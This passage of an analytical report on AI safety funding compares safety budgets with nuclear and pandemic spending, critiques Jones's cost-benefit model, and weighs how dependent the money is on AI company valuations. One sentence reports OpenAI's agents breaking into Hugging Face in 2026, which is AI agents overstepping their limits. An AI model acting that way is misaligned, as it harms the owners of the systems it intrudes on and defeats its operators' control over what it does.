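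Parity is also a narrow standard. AI safety could be no more neglected than another field, relative to its importance, while both are still far too small. Linch thought AI safety would arguably remain extremely neglected at $10 billion, and pointed out that the world spends tens of billions of dollars a year on ice cream. Jackson Wagner suggested a much higher bar in the same thread. He would expect governments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as they do on the military, and many people to work on the problem simply because it is their job.

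### Safety's share of spending on AI

Another approach is to compare safety spending with spending on the activity that creates the risk. Anthropic estimates that safety work used 6% of its research computing, which implies about $1 for safety for every $16 of other research computing. Few industries publish similar figures, but the nuclear figures allow a rough comparison.

| Safety spending | Compared with | Share |
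|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety compute, one week in July 2026 | All its computing for AI research and development | about 6% |
| US reactor owners' security, 2017 | Cost of generating nuclear power, 2023 | about 5% |
| All five reactor items with published costs | The same | about 10% |
| US nonproliferation programmes | US spending on nuclear weapons, 2025 | about 5% |

Anthropic's share looks ordinary compared with these, which is only weak evidence that it is adequate. Reactor owners run a mature technology under a strict regulator, and their 10% leaves out safety work that has no separate budget. The share for nuclear weapons is only what one government chose to spend.

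The main objection to this yardstick is that capability budgets go mostly to chips, while safety work often needs fewer of them. Epoch AI estimated that computing for research and development made up 42% of Anthropic's costs in 2025, and 45% and 59% of costs at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai during parts of that year. Staff accounted for 15% of MiniMax's costs and 23% of Z.ai's. Anthropic warned that safety research usually uses less computing than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure its total safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

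The ratio can therefore get worse while safety work grows. In 2023, charities and the four relevant companies spent $114 million on AI safety, equal to 26% of Anthropic's computing bill of $433 million. The current total of $3.9 billion is 34 times as much, partly because it counts more kinds of spending, but it equals about 10% of Anthropic's computing bill, which now runs at $40 billion a year.

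A falling ratio could still matter if bigger models bring new dangers as fast as companies add chips. Gan's model assumes something close to this, because it makes the speed of safety learning depend on safety's share of computing power rather than the amount. A company that doubles its chips and keeps safety at 5% therefore learns no faster. That assumption suits the monitoring of AI agents, which grows with their use, better than it suits basic research, where a method that researchers discover once may work on many later models.

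In Gan's model, learning early is an advantage, so the best plan can be to lower safety's share of computing power over time. If that computing power is taken from customers, the best plan starts by giving safety more than a third of all computing power and cuts the share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Anthropic's 6% could fit such a plan only if its share was once several times higher.

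The boundary between safety and capability work also affects the ratio. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider that boundary too fuzzy for any measure to be perfect. Like Dean and Larsen, they would rather class harmless work as capability work than class capability work as harmless. They also treat work that needs little computing as negligible, so a ratio built on their definition would understate safety work.

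### Jones's model of optimal spending

Both yardsticks so far are relative. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tries to find the right amount directly, using the cost-benefit methods that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. The main version of the model works as follows:

1. **Value of life.** Agencies value an American life at about $10 million. Jones assumes that the danger comes in ten years, when a 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40, and lowers the value to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is worth about 120 years of average consumption.
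2. **Risk.** AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, once, at the end of the ten years. Removing the whole risk would be worth 1% of 120, or 1.2 years of consumption per person.
3. **Effectiveness.** No amount of money can remove half of the risk. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of the rest, and a second year's income would remove half of what then remained.
4. **Choice.** Society increases safety spending until another dollar of it is worth no more than a dollar of consumption.

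If the country spends a share *s* of its income on safety each year for ten years, the remaining risk is

$$\delta(s) = 1\% \times \left(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5^{10s}\right)$$

Jones finds that the best share is 15.8%, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2% if spending a year's income removes only a fifth of the removable risk. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the best share to 29.5%.

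Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In about a third it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending barely worked. One per cent of American national income is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. That is about 80 times what the world spends on AI safety, as counted by the purpose test.

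These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income but removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth only 0.4 years by the values in the second step. The formula appears to count ten years of spending in the fall in risk but only one year in the cost.

If the cost includes all ten years, the first dollar of safety spending returns about 42 cents at a 1% risk, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The best share of income is 8.3% at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so anyone who trusts that survey can still conclude, as he does, that spending should be large. But with all ten years counted, his claim that even a 1% risk justifies very large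 spending would need another assumption, such as giving some weight to future generations.

The effectiveness assumption in Jones's formula, by contrast, probably makes it undervalue modest growth in a small field, even if the formula overstates the case for spending 8% of national income. Under this assumption, raising yearly spending from $4 billion to $8 billion achieves almost exactly as much as raising it from $100 billion to $104 billion. If people take the best opportunities first, as logarithmic returns imply, the first increase should achieve far more.

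In a related calculation, Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner facing a 1% risk would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. The calculation avoids the question of effectiveness by assuming that these payments make a good outcome certain. That share is therefore the most it would be worth paying for complete safety, which no existing measure provides.

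### What critics answer

The risk estimate has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari notes that question framing and other biases can distort survey answers about rare events. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many of the survey's questions were asked "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Lashkari also doubts that anyone can separate safety spending from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both.

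Lashkari compares AI with climate change, a more familiar threat whose trends and harms are easier to predict. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of its national income, or roughly $190 billion to $370 billion a year, on limiting climate change. This suggests that a country can spend Jones's 1% on a global threat, but 8% would be at least six times what the United States spends on climate change.

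In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used Jones's results to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2024. A commenter objected that more money might not buy safety, since people in the field often accuse one another of making the risk worse, and feared that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. This is a strong objection to a sudden increase in spending but a weak one to gradual growth, which lets funders stop what fails.

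Another commenter pointed out that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million value Jones puts on an American life. Impatient_Longtermist agreed but thought Jones was addressing American policymakers, who routinely use the $10 million figure and count mainly American lives. That reply is reasonable, but it means that a donor who is free to help anyone can't use Jones's result to decide where money does the most good.

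Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the threat from AI but doubts that governments value protection from extinction as highly as Jones assumes. She tests this against American spending on asteroid defence, which by her rough estimate halved a risk of 2.4 in a million per year and so lowered the ten-year risk by 12 in a million. Among 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives on average. The spending was at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses. If Jones's formula used $0.75 million instead, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk from AI would be zero.

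The asteroid figures are better evidence of how much governments will spend on a risk than of how much they should spend. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA, so the low spending is weak evidence that people don't care. Chevalier suggests that spending is low because the public may find small probabilities hard to judge and because each country has a reason to let others pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and other countries spend almost nothing. She expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because a country that ignores the danger also gains an immediate economic advantage.

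### The same method for nuclear war and pandemics

Jones writes that the framework could apply to other existential risks, such as asteroids and climate change. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, without appealing to the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

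A simple version of the calculation supports them. The table gives each danger a 1% chance in the next ten years, values each of 340 million American lives at $7.5 million, and excludes everyone else. The chances and death tolls for nuclear war and pandemics are invented for illustration.

| Danger | Share of Americans killed | Value of removing the risk, per year | Current spending | Cut in risk that would justify doubling it |
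|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | All | $2,550 billion | $3.9 billion | 0.15% |
| Nuclear war | A third | $850 billion | $3.7 billion | 0.4% |
| Pandemic | A tenth | $255 billion | $2.2 billion | 0.9% |

The last column shows how small a reduction in risk would justify the extra spending. For example, doubling the nuclear budget would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of war from 1% to 0.996%. By this method, all three fields are probably underfunded. AI safety needs the smallest reduction only because the table assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

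The method is also easier to defend outside AI. Most nuclear wars and pandemics would leave survivors, so adding up individual deaths is less controversial than it is for extinction. A country that stockpiles vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, so it has less reason to leave the spending to others. Biosecurity also has a rough estimate of how well spending works, the World Bank's figure that up to $3.4 billion a year for five years would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Using the table's values, $3.4 billion a year would be worth spending if it prevented only 1.3% of the assumed risk.

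## Whether the money will last

A new vaccine, a way to verify a treaty or a reliable method for supervising AI can take ten years to develop. For such work, a field's total funding over the decade is a better guide to neglectedness than this year's spending. Suppose one field gets $1 billion every year, while another gets $4 billion this year and its funding then halves each year. The second field looks four times as crowded today, but over ten years it receives about $8 billion and the first receives $10 billion. For a ten-year project starting now, the second field is therefore slightly more neglected.

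Funding also achieves less when it is unsteady. A health department that trains 100 specialists during an emergency and lays off 80 of them three years later has to train most of them again when the next outbreak comes. A donor may therefore do more good by keeping a few teams together when budgets are low than by adding to a budget at its peak.

### Pandemic budgets before and after three emergencies

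Public health experts often describe outbreak funding as a cycle of panic and neglect. The table shows one American budget through each of three emergencies.

| Emergency | Budget | Before | Emergency money | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Civilian biodefence | $0.4 billion (2001) | $7.6 billion (2005) | $6.7 billion (proposed for 2014) |
| Ebola, 2014 | CDC's work on outbreaks abroad | about $0.06 billion a year | $1.2 billion over five years | $0.11 billion (2018) |
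| COVID-19, 2020 | BARDA | $0.56 billion (2020) | tens of billions | $1.05 billion (2026) |

All three budgets ended up higher than they started, so "neglect" is too strong a word for what happened to the totals. The money that followed the anthrax letters lasted especially well. The letters killed five people in the autumn of 2001, and on 10 January 2002 President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. The health department asked for $4.3 billion in bioterrorism-related spending for 2003, a 45% increase, including five times the 2002 amount for bioterrorism research at the National Institutes of Health (CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending*). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that BARDA's funding more than doubled as late as 2009. Watson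 and Watson describe support from both parties, under Bush and then Obama, which probably helps explain why the money lasted.

The size of the jump depends on what counted as biodefence in 2001. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* puts the budget thirteen years after the attacks at nearly 11 times its earlier level. Since Sell and Watson counted $6.69 billion for 2014, that implies a starting point of about $600 million, not $414 million. With either starting point, biodefence became a much larger field and remained large.

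The cuts fell mostly on state and local health departments. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment and hired staff after 2001, in what *Giants on Clay Feet* calls a "brief surge". CDC's preparedness grants fell from more than $900 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020. They have since risen to $735 million, which after inflation is worth less than half of the 2002 amount.

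### How emergency money disappears

Emergency laws usually provide a single sum with a time limit. The Ebola money was part of a $5.4 billion package that Congress approved in December 2014. By early 2018 it was running out, and CDC was preparing to scale back its work in 39 of the 49 countries where it had been helping to prevent epidemics. Congress then nearly doubled the regular budget for this work, which avoided the worst cuts. But managers had already spent months planning to close programmes. It's also hard to recruit a good epidemiologist for a job that may end in a year. American wastewater monitoring is now in a similar position because it still depends on leftover COVID-19 money.

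Attention to a particular threat also fades. When the Zika virus spread through the Americas in 2016, Congress took about seven months to approve new money, and the Obama administration moved roughly $500 million out of the Ebola fund in the meantime. In March 2022, when COVID-19 was still killing thousands of Americans a week, the Biden administration asked for another $22.5 billion and got none of it. Congress also declined to provide the $88 billion over five years that the administration wanted for future pandemics. In 2023 it took back about $27 billion that agencies had not yet spent.

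Successful prevention is hard to tell apart from waste. If a programme halved the yearly chance of a terrible pandemic from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one in ten years would fall from about 18% to just under 10%. That is a large benefit, but even without the programme there would be about an 82% chance of no such pandemic in that decade. A politician who wants to cut the budget could point to ten years in which nothing happened, and nobody could prove that the programme was the reason.

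### Nuclear programmes after the Cold War

Support for reducing nuclear risk declined more slowly. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York against the arms race. Public interest faded after the Soviet Union collapsed, but government spending on reducing the danger rose at first. From 1991 the United States paid to dismantle Soviet missiles and guard bomb material, and by 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons left.

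The institutions shrank over the next thirty years. In 1999 the United States closed its independent arms control agency and moved the work into the State Department. The bureaus that inherited it merged and lost staff in 2025. Russia let the main agreement behind the dismantling programme lapse in 2013. The National Nuclear Security Administration's nonproliferation account had about $2.3 billion in 2012, or roughly $3.3 billion at today's prices. It has $2.37 billion in 2026, though it now also covers counterterrorism and emergency response. The MacArthur Foundation's exit also removed much of the charitable money.

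Some of this decline was reasonable, because the number of warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. But budgets and staff did not recover when the danger began to grow again. Rebuilding will be slow, because learning to negotiate warhead inspections takes years of practice, and there have been few such negotiations recently.

One programme largely avoided yearly budget disputes because customers paid for most of it. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and American power companies bought it as reactor fuel. Because the companies needed the fuel, the programme could continue whether or not Congress was interested in nuclear risk.

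### Government AI institutes and the incidents of 2026

The British and American AI institutes date only from late 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Their history already looks like the start of a cycle. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and Congress then gave the American centre only a fifth of what the previous administration had wanted. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that government institutes have struggled to keep staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He suggested that charities could pay experts now and regulators could hire them later.

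Alarm about AI rose sharply after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, a post by a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI drew more than 170 million views, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic大瓜被扒出*, 2026). Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called for slower development. A backlash followed within days. In a post seen by nearly six million people, the blogger Kevin Bass accused the field of promoting fears of catastrophe and then collecting the budgets meant to deal with them.

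So far the alarm has had little visible effect on government budgets. The $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill became law about three months after the anthrax letters, whereas Congress was still negotiating its 2027 budget four months after the Hugging Face break-in. Charities moved faster. Coefficient Giving made large new commitments to AI safety in August, although it was already expanding. Government spending on AI safety has not surged, so a fall in public attention would do limited damage to it. Governments provide only about 4% of the $3.9 billion a year that AI safety receives under the purpose test.

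### Where the $40 billion projection comes from

Funding for AI safety depends much more on how well AI companies do. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent 10% of those assets a year, American giving would rise by "$40-ish billion", four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

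That is a projection for all causes, and both of its inputs are uncertain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger said the range of outcomes was much wider than one number suggests, because the assets depend on the value of two volatile companies. The political theorist Rob Reich, debating him, doubted the 10%. He said even wealthy Americans have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. The two rates aren't quite comparable, since Reich's seems to be a share of personal wealth and Ransohoff's is a share of money already set aside for charity, but Reich's is still a useful warning that rich people tend to give slowly.

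The table shows new giving per year for different assumptions. The 5% column is the minimum that American law requires of private foundations.

| Charitable assets | 1.5% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion, Berger's rough figure | $6 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| $80 billion, after an 80% crash | $1.2 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |

Reich also said that $40 billion might be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years should want to spend their money before then.

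AI safety will get only part of any of these sums. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, and AI workers care about common causes as well as unusual ones. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a group who gave that sum to help farm animals after hearing a podcast. Berger compared the projected $40 billion to the 2025 American cuts to foreign aid, which were about as large, so donors could spend all of it replacing what governments stopped funding. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, slightly more than charities are expected to give it in 2026. At 25%, it would get $10 billion a year. But 5% of the smallest figure in the table is only $60 million.

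### From a pledge to a grant

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Bradley Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that its seven founders had already promised to give away 80% of their equity, and that about half of its employees take part in a donation-matching scheme.

None of this money has yet been granted to anyone working on AI safety. Anthropic named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of the fund, and said its safety research would continue inside the company. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Unlike a foundation, it won't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish tax returns (Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026), so outsiders may find it hard to tell how much it gives.

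The value of the pledge has already changed a lot. In late October, Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) put the 5% at around $100 billion, assuming investors would value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Three weeks later, an updated version of the same news agency report in Digital Journal put it at around $70 billion. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes the stake worth $75 billion. The $25 billion difference between the October estimate and the listing is more than six times what the world spends on AI safety in a year. The founders' pledges were worth about $38 billion at the company's February valuation of $380 billion, so they may now be worth up to $150 billion, before allowing for dilution from any new shares.

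A donor who has kept such a pledge may still not have paid a charity. Many will put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them the tax deduction at once but lets them choose the recipients whenever they like. Berger thinks these accounts pay out about 20% of their assets a year on average. Reich replied that nobody publishes figures for individual accounts, and that some people leave the money there for life. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, much of the new money might take years to give out even when donors are willing, because there are too few grantmakers.

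### What a crash in AI valuations would do

In October 2026 Chen asked a group of AI safety strategists how likely it was that the value or revenue of the frontier AI companies would fall by about 80% within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and said they would have guessed higher. This is very weak evidence for any particular number, but it shows that people close to the field take the possibility seriously.

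It is easier to estimate how much of the money depends on AI companies than how likely that money is to fall. Companies directly spend about half of the $3.9 billion, on their safety staff and Anthropic's safety compute. The $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation depends on its 26% stake in OpenAI. Together these make up about 55% of the total. If this money fell by 80% and all other funding stayed the same, AI safety would have about $2.2 billion a year, the same as the narrow biosecurity total. If the other donors are as exposed as Chen suspects, and only government funding stayed the same, it would have about $0.9 billion a year, a quarter of the narrow nuclear total.

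Spending probably wouldn't fall as fast as share prices. Anthropic has enough cash to keep paying safety researchers through a long slump, though it has promised to spend far more on computing than it holds in cash. Coefficient Giving has begun to spread its risk by drawing on more donors. Its co-founder Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that donors other than her and her husband provided more than $200 million of its giving in 2025. These donors reduce the risk less if they work at AI companies.

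The field lost a major donor when FTX collapsed in 2022. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that the effective altruism movement is still dealing with the consequences. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worries that grantmakers may be returning to the freewheeling habits of 2022. A fall in share prices would be less damaging than FTX's fraud in one respect, because charities could keep the grants they had already received.

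A crash might also reduce the need for the money. If valuations fell because AI had stopped improving, dangerous systems would be further away and safety researchers would have more time. One commenter on Chen's questions thought funding might be worth much less in that case. But valuations could fall for other reasons, such as a price war or, in Chen's example, a government shutting Anthropic down in favour of a competitor. AI would then be as dangerous as before, and there would be less money for safety research.

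A donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI could keep some money back for this. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar is worth five times as much in a field that has lost 80% of its funding. With a 10% chance of a crash, the expected value of a dollar held in reserve, compared with a dollar spent at today's level of funding, is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$$

If the crash also halved the importance of AI safety, the result would be 1.15, and the advantage would disappear if importance fell by four-fifths. The calculation leaves out the value lost by waiting, which could easily exceed 40% for research that needs to finish before powerful AI arrives. It also treats each year's spending separately, although much of what earlier spending achieved would survive a crash.

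Dependence on AI wealth can also affect what charities are willing to do. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now rises and falls with the value of those companies. A safety group that persuades a government to slow AI development might lower the share prices its next grant depends on. Nobody has shown that this has changed a group's advice, but the risk is a good reason to want some donors who made their money outside AI.

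### Laws, customers and repeated incidents

AI safety spending may prove more durable than pandemic spending because it could grow along with spending on AI. *About me and Manifund*, a memo about the grantmaker's plans, estimated that the world spent about 1,000 times as much on frontier AI in 2025 as on AI safety, and that spending on AI was growing two- to fivefold each year. Safety spending would grow just as fast if the ratio stayed the same, and the memo predicted that it would grow faster. Judging by Anthropic's computing bill, safety's share has fallen since 2023, but total spending has grown so much that safety still gets far more money. If spending on AI falls, safety spending could fall with it.

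Laws give some protection against a fall in spending. American reactor owners still pay for the extra guards that regulators demanded after the September 2001 attacks, because the rules stayed in force. Public health laboratories had no such protection, because they had grants instead of legal duties. The new AI laws in California, New York and the European Union also create continuing duties. However, a small team can carry them out, so the laws would preserve only a little of the current spending.

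Customers are a steadier source of money for some kinds of work. A bank that uses AI agents will want them to resist hackers and follow instructions whether or not AI is in the news. Like the sale of diluted Russian uranium, this demand doesn't depend on politicians' interest in catastrophes. But in a downturn, companies could more easily cut work that customers can't see, such as research on models that deceive their developers.

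AI incidents may also keep attention high because they happen so often. If public concern halves each year after a scare, it falls to an eighth of its peak in three years, but a new scare every year would keep it from falling below half. But preparedness grants to health departments shrank even though anthrax, SARS, bird flu, swine flu, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19 all alarmed Americans within twenty years, about one every three years. People may also get used to incidents in which nobody dies, as they have to most data breaches.
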